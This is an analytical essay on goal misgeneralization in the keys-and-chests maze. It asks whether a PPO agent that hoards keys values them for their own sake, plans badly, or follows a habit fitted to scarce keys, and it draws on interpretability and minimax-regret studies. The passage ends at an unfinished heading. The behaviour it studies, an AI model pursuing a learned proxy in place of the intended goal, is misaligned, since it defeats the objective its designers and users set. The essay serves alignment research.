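The policy sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret anywhere. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and π's worst-case regret is at most ε, which also bounds its regret in deployment. The guarantee requires that key-rich levels be available to the program that selects levels, so it would not have helped designers who had no way to generate them. It also requires that the reward be correct on those levels.

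Regret is hard to measure because one must know the best possible return, so the team compared two estimates. The first uses an exact solver written for the game. With three chests to open, the solver tries all 21,600 ways to choose and order three keys and three chests so that the agent always has a key when it needs one, and finds the best return. This is close to the perfect chest-opener that Barnett had wanted for comparison, although the team used it to score levels, not to compare routes. The second estimate needs no knowledge of the game. It subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level.

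The results in keys and chests depended heavily on how regret was estimated. ACCEL, the most flexible method, copies and edits high-regret levels. It was robust at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, when it used the exact solver, but it did worse than ordinary training when it used the estimate based on past performance.

This is probably because chests are rare in key-rich levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. Suppose a perfect player could open three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one and now opens one on average. The estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is about two chests, so the program discards a level the agent badly needs. In this game, using the past-performance estimate did not raise the share of key-rich levels above their share in the original mixture, and ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have made the error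 worse.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and objects but could not change how many keys and chests a level had. When the team allowed edits that randomly made either keys or chests scarce, ACCEL filled its collection with key-rich levels under both estimates, even when the original mixture contained none. A method that selected levels with low return instead of high regret failed altogether. The team suspect it kept choosing levels where the agent never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from.

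### A cause that all three explanations accept

Across the runs with ordinary training, the team changed the mixture of levels but kept the reward, network and algorithm the same. The agents went from misgeneralizing to behaving as intended, which is good evidence that the failure comes from too little practice with spare keys, as the counting argument suggests. But all three explanations predict this improvement, so it isn't evidence about what the agent had learned in place of the intended goal.

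On the terminal-desire reading, the agent values keys for their own sake and loses reward whenever it detours for a spare one. Training on enough key-rich levels would weaken that desire, or limit it to keys that still have a chest to open. On the wrong-plan reading, the agent already pursues chests but misjudges how many keys it needs, and training on key-rich levels corrects the misjudgment. On the heuristic reading, the agent follows a rule such as "go to the next key". That rule gets less reward in these levels than one that sends the agent to a chest once it has enough keys, so training replaces the first rule with the second.

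The slow correction behind the 10% threshold does not count against the wrong-plan reading. A person who wanted chests and had merely overestimated the number of keys required would notice the mistake after a few mazes, not after 31,000, but PPO only adjusts the network's weights slightly in whatever direction improves the average. When 99 levels in 100 are key-poor, correcting a bad plan improves that average very little, and so does weakening a desire or replacing a habit.

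## The case that the agent values keys for their own sake

On the terminal-desire reading, the agent collects spare keys because picking up keys is one of its goals, whether or not they will open anything. The agent never encountered spare keys in training, so nothing there conflicted with this goal. This reading can explain the agent's behavior in the test without assuming that it miscounts or plans badly, because it pursues keys for the same reason as in training and the test has more of them.

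### Keys alone, or keys and chests

If the agent values keys for their own sake, it may value nothing else and open a chest only when one lies in its path, as Barnett predicted, or it may value chests too.

An agent that valued only keys would have no reason to walk to a chest after picking up the last key. It might reach one by chance, but chests are scarce in the test levels. Yet the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained usually opened its last chest. Training also discouraged valuing only keys, because an agent that had collected every key and still held one or two had to go to a chest to earn more reward.

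The agent's behaviour towards its inventory also favours the mixed version. Once the agent has collected every key in the maze, the only keys left on screen are the inventory icons in the corner. An agent that cared only about keys, and could not tell an icon from a real key, would head for the corner in nearly every episode. This agent did so only occasionally, which is easier to explain if chests attracted it too.

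The agent could also value either having keys or getting them. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that valued having keys would lose something each time and might hoard them. This agent did use its keys, though late, so if it values anything about them, it more likely values picking them up.

The remaining version has the agent value both picking up keys and opening chests. How much would it have to value a key in order to leave the last chest until the end? Suppose that opening a chest is worth 1 to the agent, that picking up a key is worth *v*, and that it discounts the future as in training. One chest and one spare key remain, equally far from the agent and *d* steps apart. Ignoring the first stretch of the walk, which is the same either way, the agent does better by fetching the key first if

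*v* + 0.999^*d* > 1 + 0.999^*d* *v*,

which holds only when *v* is greater than 1. It must value a key more than a chest.

The answer changes if opening the last chest ends the episode, as it does in the re-creation by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. An agent that opens the chest first can then no longer collect the key, so the right-hand side is 1. With *d* = 50, fetching the key first is the better choice whenever *v* exceeds about 0.05. An agent that valued keys even slightly would then behave as the team observed.

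Langosco and colleagues do not say whether an episode ended when the agent opened the last chest. Even if it did, the agent could not have learned this by opening the last chest in training, because half the chests in every training level stayed closed for lack of keys. If episodes did not end this way, the case that the agent values keys for their own sake depends on a stronger claim, made in the caption in the 2021 preprint, that the agent values keys more highly than chests.

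### How a key could acquire value

The agent never earned a reward for collecting a key, so anyone who defends this reading has to explain how the agent came to value keys. The most likely explanation is that PPO assigns credit to moves that come before a reward.

At the start of training, the agent moves roughly at random. It steps on a key and gets no reward. Later it steps on a chest and gets a reward. This exceeds the critic's prediction of almost no reward, so PPO makes the moves just before the chest more likely. It also raises the critic's estimate for similar pictures, in which the agent holds a key and a chest is near. After many such episodes, the estimate is higher for most pictures with a key in the inventory.

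From then on, a pickup improves the outlook before any chest opens. For each move, the algorithm computes

δ = reward + 0.999 × (estimate after the move) − (estimate before the move).

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 just before the agent steps on a key and 0.9 just after. The reward is zero, but δ is about 0.4, so PPO makes the step onto the key more likely. The critic then learns to give higher estimates when the agent is near a key, and the same process reinforces the steps that lead there.

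When the chest comes much later than the key, most of the credit for fetching the key has to come from the rise in the critic's estimate. The advantage of a move is its own δ plus a weighted sum of the δs of later moves. Each further step into the future multiplies the weight by 0.999 × 0.95, where 0.95 is the team's setting for a parameter called λ. At that rate, the δ from a chest opened 50 steps after the pickup counts for only about 7% of its size.

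As the agent becomes skilled, the critic predicts the pickup and the jump shrinks. The estimate now includes keys that are still in the maze, and moving away from them lowers it slightly. When the agent opens a chest, it receives a reward of 1 and the estimate falls by about 1, because the agent has one less key to spend. Valuing each key at about one chest's reward therefore matches the rewards throughout training. If the critic still valued keys this way in a level with 8 keys and 4 chests, it would predict about eight rewards when only four are available.

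Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to pick up a proxy that tracks the intended objective in training and is easier to learn. They argue that keys are easier to learn to value because the agent reaches keys more often than it opens chests, which matters mainly early in training. They also suggest that a proxy may depend on simpler features. This second reason seems to fit the game better, because a network only has to notice keys to value them correctly in training, while valuing them correctly everywhere requires comparing the number of keys with the number of chests.

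This mechanism explains an attraction to keys better than it explains why keys come first. A key brings reward only when the agent later uses it to open a chest, so its learned value should be slightly less than that of a chest the agent can open now. An agent with such values would have almost no preference between the two, so it would mostly go to whichever was nearer. If it visited 8 keys and 4 chests in random order, the last object would be a chest in only a third of levels, but the actual agent "routinely" left a chest until last. The need to hold a key before opening a chest pushes chests somewhat later in the order, but probably not enough to explain this difference. The terminal-desire reading therefore requires a further assumption, such as that early training left the agent with an exaggerated value for keys, and there is no direct evidence of that.

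### What a limited learner gains from a proxy

A second line of support comes from work on why evolution might have given animals desires for things other than offspring. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues distinguished the fitness they used to judge an agent from the reward the agent learned from. They searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness. The candidates included fitness itself, so the best reward could not do worse than fitness, and the question was whether it would do better.

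In one experiment, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird planned its moves with a learned model of its surroundings, but the model relied on the false assumption that the bird needed to know only what it could currently see. When the bird earned reward only for eating, it ate about 1 worm on average, because it kept basing its plans on places where it had once found food. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward the team found, which gave a small weight to eating and a large weight to doing things the bird had not done recently, the bird ate about 409.

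Their other experiment is closer to keys and chests. The agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped, and fitness was again just the number of meals. When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best of 54,000 candidate reward functions also rewarded a hungry agent when a box was half open. Opening a box, like picking up a key, is useful only for what it leads to, yet agents rewarded for it ate more. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even longer, but those agents spent too little time eating, so rewarding a means can help or harm depending on the reward's strength.

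The learners benefited because they were limited. An agent with unlimited time and a correct picture of the world would eventually do as well as possible by learning from fitness alone. The network in the maze is also limited because it has no memory, so a simple pull towards keys may get it more chests than trying to work out the best route through all the objects.

The experiments by Singh and colleagues support the terminal-desire reading less than this comparison suggests. Their agents received a reward for the proxy from the start, but the maze agent never received one for keys. The results make it plausible that rewarding keys could help a limited learner open chests, but they are not evidence that a learner rewarded only for chests will come to value keys.

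Singh and colleagues also draw a distinction that counts against this reading. They compare a reward built in from the start to what psychologists call primary reward, such as food for a hungry animal. They compare a learned value function, which is what the critic computes, to secondary reward, which something acquires by predicting primary reward. They warn against equating secondary reward with intrinsic reward, meaning a reward for doing something for its own sake. Secondary reward loses its power unless primary reward keeps following it. By this standard, whatever value keys acquired in the maze was secondary. But the agent was no longer learning in the key-rich levels, so that value could not fade as it collected useless keys, and the agent may make the same moves as one that values keys for their own sake.

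### Mill on money

Long before anyone trained a neural network, philosophers described how people can come to value something for its own sake after first valuing it only as a means. The classic account is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill held that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he had to explain why they also seem to desire virtue, power, fame and money for themselves. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and its worth lies entirely in what it will buy. But people associate it so strongly with the things they want that they come to want the money itself. Mill wrote that "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it", and can keep growing while the desires for what money could buy fade.

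A person can want money for its own sake even though it is useful only as a means, because what money is good for doesn't determine what the person wants. Likewise, keys in the game are good only for opening chests, but that doesn't settle what an agent trained on the game wants.

Mill's account fits the mixed version better than the keys-only one. He thought that happiness remains a person's end and that money becomes part of it, sometimes a larger part than the things it was a means to. An agent that had gone through the same change would value both keys and chests, perhaps keys more.

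The comparison with Mill's lover of money fits less well in the episodes where the agent chases its inventory icons. Mill's lover of money wants to possess it and is happier for having it, but the agent in these episodes already has the keys whose pictures it is chasing. It seems to be drawn to the look of a key, which would be strange if it wanted keys themselves, though an agent that wanted keys but perceived them poorly might also chase the pictures.

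Mill also held that to desire a thing for itself is to find the idea of it pleasant, and that we can learn what people desire only through practised self-observation, helped by observation of others. For the maze agent, we have no self-observation to draw on, only its moves and its network. Mill allowed that people can keep doing from habit what they no longer desire, so even a person's persistent collecting would not prove a desire to collect.

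### A forecast is not a desire

The mechanism described earlier leads the critic to rate keys highly, but the critic's estimate is a prediction of reward, and it can be high even if the agent doesn't want keys for their own sake. If the critic predicts eight rewards in a level with four chests, it has overestimated the reward to come, and that mistake supports the wrong-plan reading at least as well as the terminal-desire reading.

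Besides, the policy does not use the critic's estimates when it acts. The agents in the box experiment did act on their estimates, taking whichever action had the highest one except for occasional random moves. But with PPO, a researcher could delete the critic after training and the agent would make exactly the same choices. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues even found that the policy and the critic favoured different things. So if the maze agent has a desire for keys, it has to be in the policy.

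Defenders of this reading can argue that the critic shaped the policy, since PPO reinforced key pickups according to how much they raised the critic's value estimate. The policy and the critic also share most of their network, so the policy can use whatever the critic uses to identify keys. The policy therefore probably responds to keys, but this would be much like valuing them only if it weighed them against chests rather than simply turning towards the nearest key.

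Another answer is to claim less. A behavioural objective describes only a pattern in what the agent does, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* likewise speaks of policies that behave "as if" they were pursuing a proxy. Neither claim needs a desire in the critic or anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues give a rule for inferring such an objective. If τ is the course of an episode and *R* a candidate reward, then

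η(*R* | τ) ∝ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where η(*R*) is how plausible *R* was beforehand and *p*(τ | *R*) is how probable the episode would be for an agent pursuing *R*. A common choice, which they mention, makes *p*(τ | *R*) proportional to the exponential of the total reward that *R* assigns to the episode.

The rule can compare the two versions of the key goal. Suppose the agent collects 8 keys in each of two episodes, but opens 4 chests in the first and none in the second. If *R* gives a reward of 1 for each key and nothing for chests, the two episodes are equally probable. If it gives 1 for each key and each chest, the first is *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the second. An agent that keeps producing episodes like the first is therefore better described as pursuing both keys and chests. The team did not make this calculation for keys and chests, and they warn that it quickly becomes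 intractable in large environments and that good prior plausibilities are hard to choose.

This answer cannot support the claim that the agent values keys "for their own sake". An agent that wanted only chests but overestimated how many keys it needed could produce the same episodes, as could one that followed a fixed rule, and the formula would assign all of them the same behavioural objective. Saying that the agent gathers keys because its behavioural objective is to gather keys only repeats the observation, so the objective doesn't explain the behaviour either. The pattern in key-rich levels also doesn't show what the agent would do in a maze with keys but no chests, where an agent that truly valued keys should go on collecting them.

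## The case that it wants chests but plans badly

An agent that gathers every key in the maze may want only chests. On the wrong-plan reading, the agent fetches keys because it needs them to open chests, but mistakenly fetches more than it can use. The idea goes back to adamShimi's comment under the post by jbkjr and Langosco, which gave the agent's objective as "collect all the keys and then open all the chests".

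adamShimi didn't mention faulty planning, and his wording leaves open whether the agent wants the keys as well as the chests. The wrong-plan reading treats the keys purely as preparation.

This reading explains the order of events better than a desire for keys does. An agent that wants to open chests needs keys first, so it would collect them without the exaggerated value for keys that the terminal-desire reading may have to assume. It also has a reason to spend its keys, and to walk to the last chest once there is nothing left to collect. Nor does training have to have produced a goal that was never rewarded. On this reading, the agent wants the chests it was rewarded for opening, but it decides badly when to stop collecting keys because it never had to practise that decision in training.

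### Three ways to plan badly

"Plans badly" could mean several things. The agent might assume that it will need every key. It might follow a fixed order, keys and then chests, regardless of how many chests there are. Or it might have a sound plan, to collect keys until it has enough, but be unable to tell when it has enough. The table compares these possibilities in a key-poor level (3 keys, 6 chests) and a key-rich level (6 keys, 3 chests).

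| Error | 3 keys, 6 chests | 6 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that every key will be needed | The assumption is true | Three keys are useless, but the agent wants all six |
| Always collects all keys, then opens chests | Opens three chests, the maximum, perhaps a little late | Collects six keys, then opens three chests |
| Never concludes that it has enough keys | Correct, since it never has enough for every chest | Has enough after three pickups but carries on |

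All three errors are harmless in training, and the failure to count is especially hard to correct there. A key-poor level never has enough keys for every closed chest, so a network that always acted as if keys were short would be right at every step. Learning to compare the number of keys with the number of chests would therefore earn the agent no extra reward in training, though it needs that comparison in the test.

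They differ more in how well they fit the agent's behaviour in the test. The false assumption doesn't by itself explain why the agent leaves chests until last, because an agent that expected to use every key would still do best to open a nearby chest first and fetch the other keys afterwards. It would also need to have kept an assumption from training that chests are never scarce, so there is no hurry to visit any particular one. The fixed order explains the delay directly. So does the failure to count, because the agent keeps waiting for a signal that it has enough keys and turns to the chests only when there are no keys left to collect.

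A fixed order could also explain the episodes in which the agent spends its remaining time chasing the key icons in its inventory. If it mistakes the icons for keys still lying in the maze, it never finishes collecting, because the icons stay where they are. This can't happen often, because an agent that regularly chased the icons in training would have failed to use the keys it held and lost reward. The mistake also can't fully explain why the agent gathers too many keys, since agents in the later re-creation did so too, even though held keys were marked separately.

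### Time lost or chests lost

adamShimi asked whether the agent opens every chest when it doesn't get stuck. This matters because an agent that wants chests but plans badly should open chests late rather than miss them. If it eventually opens them all, it loses only a little reward to discounting. Episodes in which it gets stuck would add little to that loss as long as they are rare. For example, if each level has four chests and the agent gets stuck with one chest still closed in one episode out of ten, it misses one chest in 40, or 2.5%.

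The drop in return that Langosco and colleagues report can't settle this without the number of chests in each level. If the agent often left chests closed, anyone who thinks it wanted chests but planned badly would need to explain why. An agent that ran out of steps while fetching its seventh key could still have wanted chests but followed a plan too slow for the time limit. It would be much harder to say this of an agent that left a chest closed when it had keys, no more to collect and plenty of time. Anyone counting unopened chests would therefore also need to record what the agent was doing when the episode ended.

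If the agent opened every chest whenever it didn't get stuck, that would be strong evidence against the idea that it values only keys. It wouldn't rule out the mixed version of the terminal-desire reading, in which the agent values both keys and chests, because such an agent would also open every chest.

### A plan made again at every step

Because the network has no memory, the agent can't make a plan at the start of a level and remember it. It can still follow a plan to collect all the keys first and then open chests, because each picture shows whether any keys are left. It doesn't need to remember which key it was heading for either, because each step towards a key brings that key closer and so usually makes it an even better choice.

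Because the agent has no memory, it can't plan badly in the way people often do, by sticking to a poor plan they made earlier without reconsidering it. It starts afresh at every step. If it misjudged how many keys it needed in one picture and got it right in the next, it would tend to waver between keys and chests. To collect nearly all the keys in level after level, it must make the same mistake in picture after picture, so the error must be a lasting feature of the network's weights.

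A bad plan of this kind produces the same moves as the rule "If there is a key in the maze, go to it; otherwise go to a chest." The bad-plan explanation differs from the rule only if the network actually plans, meaning that it works out possible future moves and where they lead before it chooses the next one. Nobody has looked for this in the keys-and-chests agent, but researchers have looked for it in agents that play a different maze game.

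### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned this game by trial and error. Like the keys-and-chests agent, it is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for simulating moves in advance. The paper counts the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to guide its actions.

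They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the board alone, so the activity already contained information about moves the agent would make much later. When drawn on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

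The routes also changed while the network was computing. In one level, the first route took a box the shortest way to a nearby target, down a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. Within a few rounds of computation, the network's activity showed a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

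Finally, they changed the plan and watched what the agent did. In 200 levels with a short and a long route, they added patterns from the probes to the network's activity to suppress the short route and start the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random patterns of similar strength. When they tried to reroute a box instead, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

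Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of the same design. They found that certain channels, which are grids of activity matching the board, each represent a direction of movement. High activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction when it reaches the square. The network's weights extend paths of high activity one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps so that another path can replace it.

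These results show that ordinary trial-and-error training can produce plans inside a network, and that researchers can find them. It is therefore reasonable to treat "the agent plans badly" as a literal claim about a plan inside its network.

### From Sokoban to the maze

Both of these networks are recurrent, so they carry information from one step to the next, and the keys-and-chests network isn't. To test how much this information matters, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels involved in planning had stored from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute their activity from the current observation and its other channels. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The network they studied therefore depends heavily on memory to plan, but it was trained with memory, and a network trained without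 it might learn to plan in another way.

There is some evidence that it can. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues report on a network trained on Sokoban with no recurrent connections, in which each observation passes once through a stack of 24 blocks. Their probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the 10th block, and their probes for the agent's movements up to about the 16th. This suggests that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move, refining the plan from block to block within a single step. Altering the plan in the first block reliably changed the agent's behaviour. The team call this evidence preliminary. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had not formed a successful plan by the 10th block.

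So the lack of memory doesn't rule out planning, but it limits planning to what one pass through the network can do. It also means researchers can't test for planning by making the agent wait. The recurrent Sokoban agents solve more levels when made to wait a few steps before moving, because they can use the time to improve their plans. Waiting couldn't help the keys-and-chests agent, because it would repeat the same computation on an unchanged picture.

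A bigger difference is that looking ahead matters more in Sokoban, where many bad moves are irreversible. In a key-poor level, almost no mistake is irreversible. Any key opens any chest, there are always chests to spare, and a poor order wastes only a little time. The agent therefore had much less to gain in training from learning to plan.

Bush and colleagues also studied a simplified version of Pac-Man, which is closer to keys and chests because the agent moves around a maze collecting things. They found little sign of plans that ran to the end of the episode, which they had found in Sokoban. Probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, though less accurately than in Sokoban. The agent often seemed to plan a path to one nearby object, such as a pill. These results are preliminary too, and this network was recurrent. If the keys-and-chests agent plans similarly,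 it may work out a route to the next key without planning the whole level.

That would fit one version of the wrong-plan reading. The planning that researchers have found in these networks is route planning, which a network can do by extending paths from square to square, without comparing two totals. The Sokoban levels that Bush and colleagues used have four boxes and four targets, so the agent never has to notice that it has more boxes than it needs. An agent could be good at finding its way to keys and chests but unable to judge how many keys are enough. But this is a bad plan for opening chests only if the route to the next key depends in some way on the chests the agent will later open. If it doesn't, the agent is planning how to reach keys, and its planning gives no reason to think that it wants chests.

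### Can a bad plan excuse anything?

A critic can object that the wrong-plan reading is too easy to defend. If the agent never opened a chest, someone could still say that it wanted chests but thought it needed more keys first. If it ran away from chests, they could say it mistakenly believed that chests open when left alone. Any behaviour can be explained as a bad attempt at the intended goal if we assume enough false beliefs, so we can't tell from behaviour alone how much to blame on the goal and how much on the planning.

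The bad-planning reading is easier to test if its defenders commit to a particular error in advance. For example, if the agent always collects all the keys before opening the chests, it should go to the chests as soon as no keys are left. If it doesn't, and neither the icons nor the time limit explains why, this version of the reading is wrong, and its defenders can't rescue it by proposing a new false belief to fit the result.

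Anyone arguing that the agent wants chests but plans badly also needs evidence of a chest goal that doesn't come from the behaviour they are trying to explain. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to move through mazes containing a piece of cheese. They found 11 channels that track where the cheese is, and could steer which goal the agent pursued by changing a single activation. Researchers could look for similar channels that track the chests, and check whether these influence the agent's moves while it is still collecting keys. An agent that wants chests should prefer to finish collecting near one. If there are keys on both sides of the maze and the only chest is on the right, it should tend to fetch the keys on the left first. Editing the channels to represent the chest on the left, without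 moving it in the maze, should then reverse the order.

Such a result would be good evidence that the keys are part of a plan for reaching chests, but it wouldn't show that the agent wants only chests. Mini and colleagues concluded that their network pursues several goals depending on the context, and the keys-and-chests agent might likewise pursue both keys and chests. Correcting the supposed error would give more decisive evidence. If the network has an internal signal for whether it holds enough keys, researchers could switch that signal to "enough" and leave everything else alone. An agent that wanted only chests should then walk past the remaining keys to the last chest, whereas one that wanted keys for their own sake should keep collecting them.

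## The case that it follows a habit fitted to scarcity

On the heuristic reading, training taught the agent only a simple rule that links what it sees to its next step. The network may have no signal for "enough keys", and no goal of opening chests that such a signal could serve.

### The rule at work

Here is one such rule:

```
if a key is in view:
    take a step towards the nearest key
otherwise, if a chest is in view:
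    take a step towards the nearest chest
otherwise:
    explore
```

The agent can follow this rule without counting its keys or the closed chests, and without predicting anything beyond the next step. It can also open chests without aiming for them, if they lie on its way to a key.

In this made-up example of a corridor, S is the agent's starting square, K is a key and C is a chest. The second level is the same as the first, but with the keys and chests swapped.

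```
Key-poor:  K . . S C C . K . C . K . C . C . C
Key-rich:  C . . S K K . C . K . C . K . K . K
```

In the key-poor level, the nearest key is three squares to the left. The agent fetches it, turns round and heads for the next key, opening a chest on the way at step 7. It opens another at step 12 on its way to the last key. With no keys left, it walks to the nearest chest and opens it at step 16. No other route through this level earns more discounted reward. The rule wastes a few steps in some layouts, such as when a chest is close and the next key is far away, but training penalizes these delays only lightly.

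In the key-rich level, the agent picks up the two keys beside it, opens a chest at step 4, picks up a third key and opens a second chest at step 8. It now holds one key, and the last chest is 11 squares behind it. A perfect chest-opener would have made the same moves so far, but would now turn back and open that chest at step 19. An agent following the rule carries on to collect the three spare keys at the end of the corridor, then opens the last chest at step 31. Langosco and colleagues describe this order, in which the agent collects all the keys before opening the last chest.

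The detour reduces the agent's discounted reward by only about 0.4%, so this rule, like the wrong-plan reading, can't by itself explain a large drop in return. If the network recognizes keys by their appearance, an inventory icon might also occasionally trigger the first line of the rule and send the agent to the corner of the screen.

The key-first rule explains why the agent collects keys first without assuming that it overvalues them. An agent following the rule doesn't have to check whether it is holding a key, as it would if it alternated between keys and chests. This may make the rule easier to learn, although nobody has shown that PPO tends to produce it for that reason.

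### How much of the maze the agent saw

A commenter under Barnett's 2019 post predicted a similar habit for an agent that sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. This agent has to explore to find anything, and the commenter thought it would need a memory of where it had been. The commenter also assumed that the agent would always see a chest between one key and the next in the training mazes. If it opened chests on sight, it would have used its first key before it found a second, so it could pick up every key it saw without ever holding a spare.

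In a maze full of keys, the commenter expected this agent to keep picking up the keys in view and not look for chests, though it would probably open any chest it came across. An agent that saw the whole maze would more easily learn to alternate between keys and chests, which would also work in the test.

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained saw the maze as pixels. Their paper doesn't say how much of the maze the agent could see at once, so it is unclear which of the commenter's two cases applies. The agent had no memory, which would have made a narrow view a serious handicap.

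*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later re-created the game and gave the agent a 15 × 15 grid, large enough for the whole 13 × 13 maze and a border. Agents trained on too few key-rich levels still misgeneralized, so the failure doesn't depend on a narrow view. With a full view, the habit is harmless in training for a different reason, which is that key-poor levels contain no spare keys.

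### Mechanisms that outlive their conditions

Evolutionary psychologists make a similar argument about animals. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Natural selection built the mechanisms an animal inherits, and those mechanisms, together with the animal's surroundings, produce its behaviour. Selection doesn't adjust what the animal does in a particular situation.

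Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it suited the need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers would instead ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Similarly, the better question about the maze is what in the network moves the agent towards keys, and how that worked when keys were scarce, rather than how a fourth key helps the agent open its last chest.

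*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that organisms behave adaptively only to the extent that present conditions resemble the past ones that shaped them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses "ecological rationality" for a similar fit between a rule of thumb and its environment. The key-first rule fitted the training mazes, and the same rule fits the test mazes less well.

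This argument is a reason not to assume that the agent must be pursuing chests just because training rewarded it for opening them. It is a much weaker argument against the agent wanting keys. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some evolved mechanisms seek goals, but they expect immediate goals such as "stay warm" and doubt that any mechanism represents fitness itself as a goal. "Get keys" could be an immediate goal of the same kind.

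The best-known popular version of the argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), has the same limit. It discusses the craving for calories that Barnett compared to his game. Yudkowsky writes that someone whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. But in his account, taste buds influence behaviour by making people want certain foods, which they then plan to get. Executing an adaptation can therefore involve both desire and planning.

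### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning, limited to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by changing the network during training so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might learn to grab rubbish when it sees it in the middle of its view, but this doesn't teach it to seek the reward.

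Turner also points out that selecting agents for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. An agent can't open a chest without a key, so training that selects for opened chests also selects for picking up keys. The result could be a set of tendencies, such as stepping left when a key is on the left, without a goal behind them.

The agent's behaviour could also come from a desire for keys. Turner expects that sufficiently intelligent agents will come to care about things that went with reward in the past, such as getting rubbish put away, and will pursue them in many situations. He denies only that they will mainly seek reward. His argument therefore explains how an agent rewarded for opening chests could end up without the goal of opening chests, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has some other goal.

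According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, the writer gwern disputed Turner's claim about reward, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute matters less for the maze agent, because none of the three explanations involves the agent seeking the reward signal.

### Shortcut policies and shortcut rewards

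*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in training. The paper adds that work on goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut *reward functions* rather than shortcut *policies*. A shortcut policy, such as the key-first rule, specifies a move for each situation. A shortcut reward function, such as one point for each key and each chest, scores outcomes, so predicting the agent's moves requires working out which ones score well.

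On shortcut policies, the paper cites *Bad Habits*, in which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents on small grid worlds. In one of them, Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key at the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. Its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key, so it has to work that out from its memory of past locations. In training, it always starts at the key's end of the corridor. Once it has learned the shortest route, it always has the key when it nears the door, so it can ignore its past locations and rely on its current one.

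Suau and colleagues tested the agent by starting it close to the door, without the key. The average test return of agents trained with PPO rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on one route in training. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from experience gathered under earlier policies, did well in both training and the test.

The paper defines this failure mathematically. Let Φ(*s*) be the part of the state *s* that the agent's representation keeps. The policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and action *a*,

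*R*^π(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ *R*^π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*),

or if the same kind of mismatch affects its predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent reached Φ(*s*) by following its policy. The right side is the reward when an experimenter puts it there, whatever the rest of the state may be. If the agent keeps track only of its location, stepping onto the door brings a reward after its usual walk, but may bring nothing if someone has put the agent next to the door.

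The keys-and-chests agent could see its inventory on the screen, so another of their experiments, Diversion, is closer to its situation. In Diversion, the agent observes both its column and its row in a maze, but its best route never enters the bottom row, so it can learn to ignore which row it is in. When a diversion forced the agent into the bottom row, the PPO agents' return again declined after they had committed to their usual route. A network can thus stop using information that it can still observe if training makes that information unnecessary. Similarly, the keys-and-chests agent may never have learned to compare its keys with the closed chests.

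Suau and colleagues distinguish their cases from those of Langosco and colleagues. In Key2Door, the agent's own routine creates the misleading link between its location and the key, whereas in keys and chests the designers built the scarcity of keys into the levels. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, defines habits as shortcuts that work only on the paths an agent typically follows. No path through a key-poor level leads to a spare key, so a key-rich level can't count as an unfamiliar path through a key-poor one. The maze agent therefore has a habit only in a looser sense.

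This difference affects which remedies could work. Taking random actions or learning from older experience can expose an agent to new paths through the same levels, but neither can add a spare key to a level with few keys. The commenter's agent with a narrow view is closer to Suau's cases, because it opens chests on sight and so has no key in hand when it meets the next one.

### Is finding a key proof of a goal?

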